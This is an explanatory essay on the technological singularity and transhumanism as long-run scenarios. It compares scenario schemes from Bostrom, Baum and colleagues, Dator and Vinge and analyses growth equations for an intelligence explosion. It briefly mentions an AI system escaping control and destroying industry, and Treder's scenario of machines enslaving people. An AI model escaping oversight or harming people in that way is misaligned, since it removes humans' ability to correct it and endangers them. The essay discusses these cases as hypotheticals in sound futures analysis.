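# The technological singularity and transhumanism as scenarios for the long-run future

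## What does it mean to treat the singularity and transhumanism as scenarios?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical, abrupt change in the human condition caused by rapid growth in intelligence or technology. It does not require anything to become literally infinite. In the best-known version, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and soon the most capable minds on Earth are machines. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of their bodies, minds and lifespans. In a transhumanist future, they have done so on a large scale, through medicine, genetics, implants or other means.

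Many of the same people have written about both the singularity and transhumanism, and much of that writing argues that one or the other will or should happen. One can also study them as scenarios, without taking either position.

### Scenario, forecast and trajectory

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. A trajectory is the path of civilisation over time, often drawn as a curve of population, output or technological capability.

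In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the preceding half-century, the world would be about seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. This is a scenario if continued growth remains an assumption and the calculation comes with some account of how people live in such a world. It becomes a forecast when someone claims that the growth will happen. The trajectory is the rising curve of output, which is the same in both cases.

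An electricity company planning for next winter can usually rely on one forecast, because the houses, power stations and customers' habits will hardly have changed. Over a century, the assumptions behind a forecast are in doubt. Bostrom gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its estimate of warming by 2100, if governments did nothing to limit it, depended on future emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them, both of which were uncertain. The panel therefore published six scenarios instead of a single middle figure, which would have hidden the assumptions behind it. Warming was 1.8°C in the lowest scenario (range 1.1 to 2.9) and 4.0°C in the highest (range 2.4 to 6.4).

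Those six climates differ along one familiar scale, but futures several centuries away can differ in kind, because trends break. The time the world economy takes to double fell sharply with the coming of agriculture and again with the Industrial Revolution, and even a careful extrapolation from the years before either change would have missed it. So people who study distant futures tend to write several scenarios and ask what each would require. Bostrom sorts them into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He leaves out futures meant as symbolism or entertainment, because a scenario in his sense has to be literally plausible.

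### The singularity, from von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x.

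The sentence is Ulam's summary, though people often quote it as von Neumann's own, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". But by his account, von Neumann thought almost as soon as the war was over that another calamity was extremely likely, and it did not come.

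In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so people had to give them the aim of serving human beings.

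The better-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

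Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows that the machine could make a better successor, but it leaves open how much better, how quickly, and whether each step gets harder than the last. The speed of a singularity depends on all three. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two strands together in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. For Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the thing. Faster technology without it would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed, and he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge listed four routes:

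- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The last of these would fit a transhumanist future equally well, and the third nearly as well. He expected rapid change by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt hardly any faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would compare to humans roughly as humans compare to animals.

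Vinge also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

In the essay, Vinge called the singularity a point at which "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers felt an opaque wall across the future. If that were strictly true, nobody could write scenarios about what lies beyond it. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a partial record of an online debate about his idea, contains a sensible answer. Humans might be like ants to superhuman minds and never grasp their thoughts, yet still predict some simple things about their behaviour, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. Vinge himself went on to describe possible outcomes, such as human extinction or a world in which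 minds of human ability do narrow jobs inside larger systems. The general outline of a future after the singularity therefore seems easier to predict than its details.

### Transhumanism, from Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, proposed the word "transhumanism" in the same decade as Ulam's obituary. *Transhumanism* (Huxley, 1957, reprinted 2015) compares humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of the business of evolution, who never asked for the job and cannot refuse it. The job is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. Huxley had mostly social means in mind: better education, towns that are not ugly, a policy to restrain population growth, and techniques of spiritual experience that people might learn as they learn to dance. He did not propose redesigning the body, and his definition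 speaks of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He presented transhumanism as a creed, and wrote that once enough people could truly say "I believe in transhumanism", the species would be on the threshold of a new kind of existence.

The modern meaning goes back to Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, which covers philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its "currently human form" through science and technology. This goes much further than Huxley did. More adds that the movement coined the term independently and learned of Huxley's use only years later.

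More's own version was extropianism. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and extropians as people who seek to increase it. More and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The Extropy Institute followed, with conferences and an email list where many people first met these ideas in the 1990s. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes the early movement as clearly libertarian, though More later distanced himself somewhat from this leaning.

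Bostrom was himself a participant, having founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998. The association was meant to serve transhumanists of all political views and to win academic respectability for a cause that some critics thought cultish. By 2005, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It was later renamed Humanity+. Even so, Bostrom (2003) still called transhumanism a "loosely defined movement" in *Transhumanist Values*, and More doubts that anyone could now list necessary and sufficient conditions that all self-described transhumanists would accept.

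### A prediction, a movement and a scenario

The association, as quoted by More, defines transhumanism as affirming both the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition. A person can accept either claim without the other.

Vinge predicted the singularity without much wanting it. He thought competition between countries and companies would keep the work going even if every government feared the result, and he admitted that he would be more comfortable if the event were a thousand years away instead of twenty. More takes nearly the opposite position. He holds that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, which "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, but in More's view transhumanists need not accept them. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* records that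 some transhumanists think the singularity is likely, while others doubt that progress in artificial intelligence will ever produce a very sudden change.

The singularity also acquired a movement. An extropian coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believes in the concept. Within about a decade, it had come to mean an activist who works to bring a singularity about and make it go well. Because the word has been used both for people who believe the prediction and for people who pursue the programme, a critic of one could easily think he had answered the other.

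Treating the singularity or transhumanism as a scenario means assuming it happens and asking what must come first, what would follow, and what an observer would see along the way. Someone can do this without expecting or wanting either future. Vinge used the same approach to describe a future he thought unlikely, one without a singularity. In that future, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate such complex design work. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever become self-aware. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Vinge did not commit himself to this outcome, but he described it specifically enough for readers to check it against events.

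Bostrom's vocabulary helps to separate the scenario from forecasts and hopes. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of extremely rapid growth will carry humanity abruptly into a posthuman condition, in which at least one basic feature of human life, such as lifespan or population, has changed radically. Its proponents usually add that this will happen within a few decades, which he points out is a logically separate claim. A five-year transition beginning in 2600 would fit the scenario but refute nearly every forecast of it. He also prefers "technological development" to "progress", since greater capability need not make things better. "Posthuman condition" is similarly neutral, since a wretched world could qualify. These precautions are useful, particularly from a founder of the transhumanist movement, but hope may still have influenced the choice of which futures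 to describe.

### How much of the distant future can anyone foresee?

A sceptic could accept all these distinctions and still think that describing the world centuries from now is a waste of time. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz came close to this view in a paper on nanotechnology and society, which Bostrom discusses. They called the issue of predictability "irrelevant" and argued that preparing for the future takes a foundation of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time.

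Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. Learning from experience is useful only if the lessons will still apply later. Watching the present helps only if present trends tell us something about what comes next, and building a resilient institution requires judging which kinds will prove resilient. This answers the claim that prediction is "irrelevant", but it establishes little more. The belief that past lessons will carry over is a prediction only in a weak sense, and Crow and Sarewitz could accept it while doubting every account of the year 2500.

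The rest of his case gives more support to long-range scenarios. He argues that predictability comes in degrees, so we can know something about the future without knowing exactly what will happen. Ruling out even one scenario is some knowledge, and so is having grounds to think one future more probable than another or to criticise someone else's probabilities as unreasonable.

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will predictably be at her destination after five hours. Similarly, parts of the very distant future that cosmologists study may be easier to predict than the politics of the next century.

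The traveller is predictable because many routes lead to her destination. Applying the example to civilisation requires some reason to think that its many possible paths also converge. Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, whichever projects they fund first. He acknowledges that the conjecture could fail if a technology is physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or if people simply never develop it. Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no dates and does not settle whether anyone will use a capability once it exists. On this view, a long-run scenario is best supported when it describes what people could eventually do and least supported when it names a year. For example, the date in Good's paper has proved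 wrong, but his argument about machines that design machines did not depend on it.

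## Which other long-run futures are they compared with?

Writers who compare long-run futures usually sort them into a few classes, most often four. Their schemes differ because they asked different questions. Bostrom asked how far technology would develop. Others asked how large civilisation would become over millions of years, what pictures of the future people already hold, or what would happen if the singularity never came. The singularity and the transhumanist future fit into most of these schemes, but they usually share a class.

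### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom draws his futures on a graph of technological development over time. A band across the middle marks the human condition, and the posthuman condition lies above it. In a recurrent-collapse future, the line rises and falls within the band. In a plateau future, it levels off within the band. In a posthuman future, it rises above the band, and in an extinction future, it ends.

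He uses "extinction" to mean dying out without a successor within roughly the next hundred thousand years. A species can also disappear by turning into something else, but he discusses that under posthumanity.

A plausible scenario of endless collapse and recovery is hard to construct. Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, and that other societies carried on where the failed ones left off. For a global cycle to continue forever, its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that know about earlier collapses, without ever killing everyone. He discusses the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that societies solve their supply problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies until the extra complexity uses more resources than it brings in. This could bring down many societies, but the cycle would end the first time one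 of them scaled back early enough to avoid collapse.

A posthuman condition, as Bostrom defines it, has at least one of these features:

- a population above 1 trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
- almost total control, for most people and most of the time, over what their senses take in
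- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change of comparable size or depth

The definition requires only one feature, so human biology need not change. A trillion people with ordinary bodies, spread over many settlements in space, would live in a posthuman condition. Conversely, if medicine raised life expectancy to 150 and made people somewhat cleverer and happier, transhumanists would have much of what they want, but humanity would not have crossed any of the numerical thresholds. If technology then stopped improving, the result would probably count as a plateau.

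Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. One trillion people is about 150 times the world population when he wrote, but by his own account the population had already grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene. Someone who had drawn up a similar list then would probably call us posthuman. Ending ageing would be enough to meet the life expectancy threshold, since people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. Familiar rates of population growth, however, would not bring the population close to one trillion within this century.

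### The case against a plateau

Bostrom quickly dismisses the idea that technology will stop at about its present level, because it would have to stop in the middle of unusually rapid change. He gives more attention to a future in which technology advances well beyond today's and then levels off permanently before reaching a posthuman condition. He considers three possible causes for this leveling off.

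Physical law might rule out any further development, but Bostrom replies that the laws of our universe appear to permit both posthuman forms of organisation and the technologies needed to build them. For this he cites his own work and that of Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Kurzweil, who are all enthusiasts. His reply needs little support, though, because a physical limit would have to rule out every item on the list, and no known law rules out a population of a trillion people.

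Humanity might never reach a posthuman condition because the remaining steps are too hard. Bostrom thinks that having many steps left, each of them feasible, would only delay that condition. A permanent barrier could exist if, for example, every route depended on systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. He mentions Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that safety mechanisms often backfire because they add complexity. The barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

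This argument infers too readily that a series of steps is feasible because each step is. Suppose that each step takes twice as much effort as the one before. The fortieth step would then take more than 500 billion times the effort of the first, and a civilisation could run out of resources even if no single step was impossible in itself. Bostrom discusses increasing difficulty later in the same paper, as an objection to the singularity, but he does not apply it to the plateau. Whether it matters depends on how fast difficulty grows compared with the resources available for research.

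Finally, humanity might decide to stop further development, or drift into institutions and attitudes that block it. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want this, how the decision would bind every country and underground movement, and how it would last for tens of thousands of years. He adds that enforcement must not itself create a posthuman condition. Worldwide mind control, for instance, might change human life enough to count as one.

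The first three demands are severe, and they make a voluntary permanent halt look unlikely. The last is weaker because it relies on the final item in Bostrom's definition, which is open-ended enough to cover almost any awkward case. Bostrom also seems undecided about it. Here he suspects that an intensive global surveillance system would count as posthuman, but towards the end of the paper his example of how a plateau could last is a very stable political system with greatly increased surveillance and control of the population.

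### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Much of this case depends on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that if people never stop doing research, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability. He compares the possible capabilities to a large box of finite size, and research to sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines which corners fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

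The analogy makes the conjecture seem more certain than it is. The last bucket of sand is no harder to add than the first, and none of the sand leaks away, whereas research may become more expensive and people can lose knowledge. If the cost of a capability grows faster than people's ability to pay for it, they may never obtain it, even if they never stop trying.

A lasting ban could also make the conjecture false. Suppose every country kept funding science but permanently banned altering human embryos. Bostrom expects that other ways to achieve the same capability would emerge, or that general advances would make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. This is plausible for a broad capability such as longer life, which several technologies might provide, but less so when only one technology would work and people have strong reasons to forbid it.

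The conjecture seems hard to refute by observation because it has no deadline. A believer can always answer that a missing capability will come later, or that it was not important or basic. The conjecture is more useful as a guide to which capabilities to include in a scenario. For that purpose, Bostrom recommends what Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can yet build.

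The conjecture does not establish that humanity will become posthuman, because most of the thresholds concern how people live, and people may never use a capability they have. But Bostrom's graph puts technological development and the human condition on the same axis, so it cannot represent a civilisation that knows how to extend life to 500 years and chooses not to.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

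In 1993, Vinge imagined that progress might end because hardware stopped improving. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) blamed software instead. In this future, programmers never learn to exploit more powerful machines. Large projects fail more and more spectacularly, so customers stop asking for better hardware, manufacturers slow down, and research on the necessary materials stagnates. Human-level AI never arrives, and neither do technologies that would have relied on it, such as general-purpose molecular assemblers. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

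The story suggests a reply to Bostrom's point that a barrier in one field would not be enough. Fields that depend on the same tool can fail together, so one barrier may have the same effect as several. But the story does not explain why the barrier would be permanent, since a programmer in the year 3000 could still solve the problem.

Vinge then described three ways history might continue. He drew them on a graph of population against technological power, covering tens of thousands of years on either side of the present.

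In Vinge's scenario A Return to MADness, environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted his talk, humanity blasts itself back to the Stone Age in one "bad afternoon" and then dwindles to extinction.

In the Golden Age, the optimistic version, population falls peacefully to about 3 billion, education spreads, and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. Vinge also recommended research on prolonging life, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would care about the long term. He thought it reasonable that the species would become "something greater" perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now. His best future without a singularity is therefore a transhumanist one, and it could cross Bostrom's threshold for life expectancy.

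In the Wheel of Time, disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists and people who salvage old software become the heroes. According to the foundation's summary, Vinge thought this the most probable of his three scenarios. In his slides, he admits that little is known about such cycles, except that the worst disaster could probably kill everyone. If so, these cycles don't meet Bostrom's requirement that the cause of collapse never be strong enough to end the species.

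Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He offered the other futures because he thought a good scenario planner should consider alternatives.

### Civilisation over millions of years

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, ask what civilisation might look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. The fourteen authors distinguish four classes of trajectory:

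- status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly similar to the present one
- catastrophe, in which one or more events cause it significant harm
- technological transformation, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course
- astronomical, in which it expands beyond Earth into the accessible cosmos

Baum and colleagues' catastrophe class covers both extinction and disasters that leave survivors. They disagree with Bostrom about the survivors' prospects of recovery. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but could never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues think survivors who lost agriculture would likely regain it, but they tentatively put the chance of industry returning at about even.

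Industry developed independently only once, in Britain, although several earlier civilisations had advanced learning and large trading networks. Survivors would also lack the cheapest coal, oil and metal ores, which would already have been used. But they could use water power, take metal from ruined cities, and know from the ruins that an industrial society was possible. One industrial revolution is very little evidence, and the authors drew their probability curves by hand to emphasise how tentative the curves were. Still, their reasons are good enough to count a permanently pre-industrial world as a possible future.

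Technological transformation and astronomical expansion are treated as separate futures because a single planet limits what a civilisation can do. However advanced a civilisation becomes, Earth offers it a fixed amount of matter, space and sunlight, and will become uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. The galaxy contains billions of planets that people might settle. Self-sufficient colonies that founded further colonies would change civilisation's trajectory enormously, but small colonies that relied on supplies from Earth would hardly change it, since they would die when Earth did.

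Such growth might look exponential at first, but the authors give a geometrical reason why it could not stay that way. Suppose a civilisation already uses each region of space as fully as it can and spreads outwards in all directions at a constant maximum speed. It then fills a sphere whose radius increases in proportion to time, so its volume can increase only with the cube of time, which any exponential curve eventually overtakes.

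Another comparison is between early and late starts. If one civilisation has grown to size 2^t at time t, another that started n doubling periods later has size 2^(t−n), which is smaller by a factor of 2^n for as long as both keep growing. If both then reach the same maximum size, the difference disappears. Likewise, if a singularity and a gradual rise lead to the same limit, the singularity only reaches it sooner, provided that civilisation survives either route.

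### Dator's four images of the future

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, classified what people believe about the future. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009), he describes how he stopped searching for one true prediction and collected images of the future instead. He looked at corporate plans, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and the closing chapters of books, and listened to his students and audiences. By 2009, he had been sorting futures into the same four archetypes for three decades, according to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009).

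Continued growth is the official view of modern governments, which aim to keep the economy expanding. Collapse covers both human extinction and a fall to a simpler way of life. In a disciplined society, people organise their lives around values such as religion, fairness or love of the land, because they think endless growth is undesirable or impossible. Transformation is the high-technology future, in which humanity takes a new "posthuman" form and spreads into the solar system. Dator set aside the "flat" image of a future just like the past, which was once common in societies that hardly changed.

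Dator groups the singularity with transhumanism. His reading list for transformation includes Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* alongside books on cyborg citizens and the genetic redesign of humans. In *Manoa's images of the futures*, Dator (2017) again places "humans, transhumans, and artilects" (artificial intellects) in one world of leisure and abundance.

Discipline is the most distinctive of Dator's classes. It resembles the decision to stop that Bostrom describes, except that Dator expects most people to accept limits willingly, for the sake of something they value more than wealth. His example also illustrates Bostrom's doubts. In the late 1970s, the Science Council of Canada tried to turn the country from a consumer society into a "Conserver Society", but Dator says better-financed pro-growth interests ended the project. Sustaining such a policy worldwide for thousands of years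 would be far harder.

Dator designed the scheme for workshops. In August 2006, more than 500 people in Hawaii each spent 45 minutes in two of four rooms that his colleagues had furnished as different versions of the islands in 2050. He asks participants to take every future equally seriously, which makes sense as a rule for discussion. But Dator also writes that all four have equal probabilities in the long run, without giving a calculation to support this. These probabilities depend on how he divided the futures. If he had separated extinction from other collapses, each of the five futures would have had a one-in-five chance under the same rule.

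### How the schemes fit together

The table matches the four schemes approximately, since none of the authors designed theirs to fit the others.

| Future | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues | Dator | Vinge (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Extinction | Catastrophe | Collapse | A Return to MADness |
| Repeated collapse and recovery | Recurrent collapse | Catastrophe | Collapse | The Wheel of Time |
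| Survivors never regain industry | Left out as implausible | Catastrophe | Collapse | Left out |
| Technology stalls near today's level | Plateau | Status quo | Left out | The Age of Failed Dreams |
| People choose to limit growth | Plateau, if permanent | Status quo | Discipline | Left out |
| Steady growth | No family of its own | Status quo, for a time | Continued growth | The Golden Age, in part |
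| **Transhumanist future without a singularity** | Posthumanity, if it crosses a threshold | Technological transformation | Transformation | The Golden Age, at its far end |
| **Singularity** | Posthumanity, by the steep route | Technological transformation | Transformation | Left out by design |
| Large-scale settlement of space | Posthumanity, if it crosses a threshold | Astronomical | Transformation | A safeguard, not a scenario |

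Only Bostrom's scheme clearly distinguishes a singularity from a slower transhumanist future within one family of scenarios. He draws both as lines rising into the posthuman condition, with the singularity's line much steeper. The lines show how fast the change happens but not who or what has changed.

The classes overlap partly because they refer to different properties. In Baum and colleagues' scheme, "technological transformation" refers to a cause, "catastrophe" to an effect, and "astronomical" to where civilisation goes. They recognise that an AI system that escaped control and destroyed industry would belong to the first two. Civilisation can also move between classes over time, unless it goes extinct. It might collapse, recover and then settle the galaxy, and Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might later return to the human condition.

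Another overlap comes from how Baum and colleagues define human civilisation, which is any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one led by robots. If machines replaced humanity and continued to build cities, "human civilisation" would continue even though the species was extinct, so whether people survive has to be considered separately.

Broad classes can also hide whether life in them is good or bad. In *From Heaven to Doomsday*, Mike Treder (2006), a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, sketched seven futures for 2100, three of which would fall under Dator's transformation. In Enslavement, intelligent machines breed people like dogs. In Uplift, an elected council offers brain implants and other enhancements to volunteers worldwide, and more than half the people on Earth accept. In Nirvana, billions copy their minds into a computer and live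 there. A planner who wrote one scenario for the whole class would have to choose among these and might not notice doing so.

### What counts as the status quo?

"Status quo" can mean that the world stays as it is, or that it keeps changing as it does now. For population, the first would mean a constant number of people and the second a constant rate of increase. A third meaning is that the rate of increase itself keeps changing in the usual way. World population growth has been slowing, so someone who continued that pattern would expect it to slow further. Baum and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of a quantity and its first and second time derivatives.

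Over a few decades, the meanings of "status quo" differ fairly little. The authors use United Nations projections that range from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100, and would accept any trajectory in that range as status quo. Over centuries, the meanings conflict. If the economy kept growing at the pace Bostrom extrapolated, the world would be more than a billion billion times richer after a thousand years, and no one could reasonably call it unchanged. Some forecasts of a singularity extend the trend in computer hardware, and some forecasts of collapse extend trends in resource depletion, so a continuing trend can lead to almost any of the other classes.

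Dator's "continued growth" scenario follows the present trend. In *fun with scenario archetypes*, a teacher in the Houston Foresight programme adapts it as a baseline in which present trends continue without major disturbances, and jokes that this is the most unlikely future of all. In Treder's "Status Quo", by contrast, people build a superintelligence, but it departs and takes its secrets with it, leaving them to live much as before.

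Baum and colleagues define the status quo as a future with no radical change in either the state of civilisation or its underlying trends, so that its important features would remain broadly recognisable to people today. This restriction is sensible, but it means that steady growth can count as the status quo only for a time. They doubt that any reasonable version of the status quo will last into the distant future, though they admit that they may underestimate how durable the present civilisation is. Anyone who offers "business as usual" as an alternative to the singularity therefore has to specify what stays constant and for how long.

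## What would have to happen for a singularity?

Accounts of the singularity disagree about what would cause it, how long it would take, and whether the superhuman minds would be machines or people. After years of organising debates between supporters and critics, Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century still share three elements:

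- acceleration: some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows faster and faster
- discontinuity: history reaches a turning point, which might take a few hours or several decades
- superintelligence: minds appear that are so capable that measures such as IQ no longer mean anything for them

A turning point that lasts for decades is abrupt only compared with the rest of history, so the second element rules out less than it seems to. It is also possible to accept some of the elements without accepting all of them. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step will matter more than earlier ones, such as the emergence of life.

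*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes how machine intelligence could appear to leap ahead suddenly even if it improved at a constant rate. If it started far below the human level, its progress would go almost unnoticed for a long time, because people hardly notice differences between very unintelligent machines. It would then cross the narrow range of human ability within a few years and keep improving.

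### Three schools

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" and finds that most of the literature falls into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had drawn nearly the same division in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He called his three groups Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong claim in each.

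Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that in both biological evolution and technology, each stage produces more capable methods, which then help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it.

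Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. By his count, the first decade of this century would bring 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the next would bring 40, and the tenth would bring 10,240. The century would total about 20,000 years of progress. He stresses that growth stays finite throughout, and that the change would look like a break only to people with present-day minds.

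Bostrom raises three objections to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in about 2045. First, the forecast required exponential trends to continue for four decades, and they may not last that long. Second, Kurzweil concentrates on fast-moving fields such as computing. The world economy, whose growth reflects every innovation in proportion to its economic importance, takes about 20 years to double. Third, if progress is exponential, it must be far faster now than in the distant past, yet the historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

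The second objection is the most damaging because it uses a measure of all technologies instead of a selection. It is not decisive, since a superintelligence that nobody had yet put to work would barely affect economic output. The third is harder to assess because neither Smil nor Kurzweil has an agreed unit for counting innovation, and without one "20,000 years of progress" has no clear meaning.

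The event-horizon school comes from Vinge's idea of an opaque wall across the future. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that nobody could predict anything about that future. It describes what a singularity would be like for people living before it but doesn't explain how growth would have to behave to produce one.

The intelligence-explosion school follows Good, but its core claim applies his feedback loop to any technology that makes minds more intelligent, including brain implants, and not only to machines. Under the school's strong claim, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a process Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction.

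Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means assuming that the future is predictable and that superhuman minds would not change the trend. Kurzweil's dates therefore cannot serve as evidence for the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, because it would disrupt the trends used to calculate those dates.

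### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the idea of a self-feeding process precise. Let I stand for the level of intelligence or technology, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends on the level it has already reached:

dI/dt = c · I^k

The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent k sets how strongly the present level affects further growth. If k is 1, doubling I doubles the speed of growth, so growth is exponential. If k is below 1, doubling I less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If k is above 1, doubling I more than doubles the speed, and I reaches infinity in a finite time.

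Starting from I = 1, the solution for k = 1 is e^(ct). For any other k, it is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1−k))

When k is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((k − 1)c), and I becomes infinite. The table uses c = 0.05 a year, so I grows by 5% a year at the start in all three cases.

| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
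| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After ten years, the three curves are still close together, and an observer with imperfect data could easily confuse them. With k = 1.5, the first doubling takes 11.7 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 years, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1.

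The likelihood of a singularity within a few decades depends on how far the exponent k exceeds 1, not just on whether it does. With k = 1.01, I reaches infinity only after 2,000 years, and after 40 years it is about 7.5, almost the same as under exponential growth.

Growth can also outpace any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Sandberg reviews models by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a quantity I grows at the rate I(1 + log I). This growth is double exponential and stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, I reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential, partly because he thought infinite knowledge implausible. But Sandberg notes that Kurzweil's model assumes computing resources grow on a fixed schedule. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, his model would also reach infinity.

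### Why nothing becomes infinite

Some economists reject any model that reaches infinity in finite time. In a paper Sandberg discusses, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen require that knowledge neither start from zero nor become infinite at a finite date. Only k = 1 satisfies both conditions, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

Sandberg replies that a model can describe growth accurately for a time without holding forever. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which physicists take as a sign that the theory doesn't apply at those points. Near the date when I becomes infinite, something the equation omits must limit growth. Machines need energy and materials, signals take time to travel, and some problems have to be solved in order. If useful knowledge is finite, growth slows as less remains to be found, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

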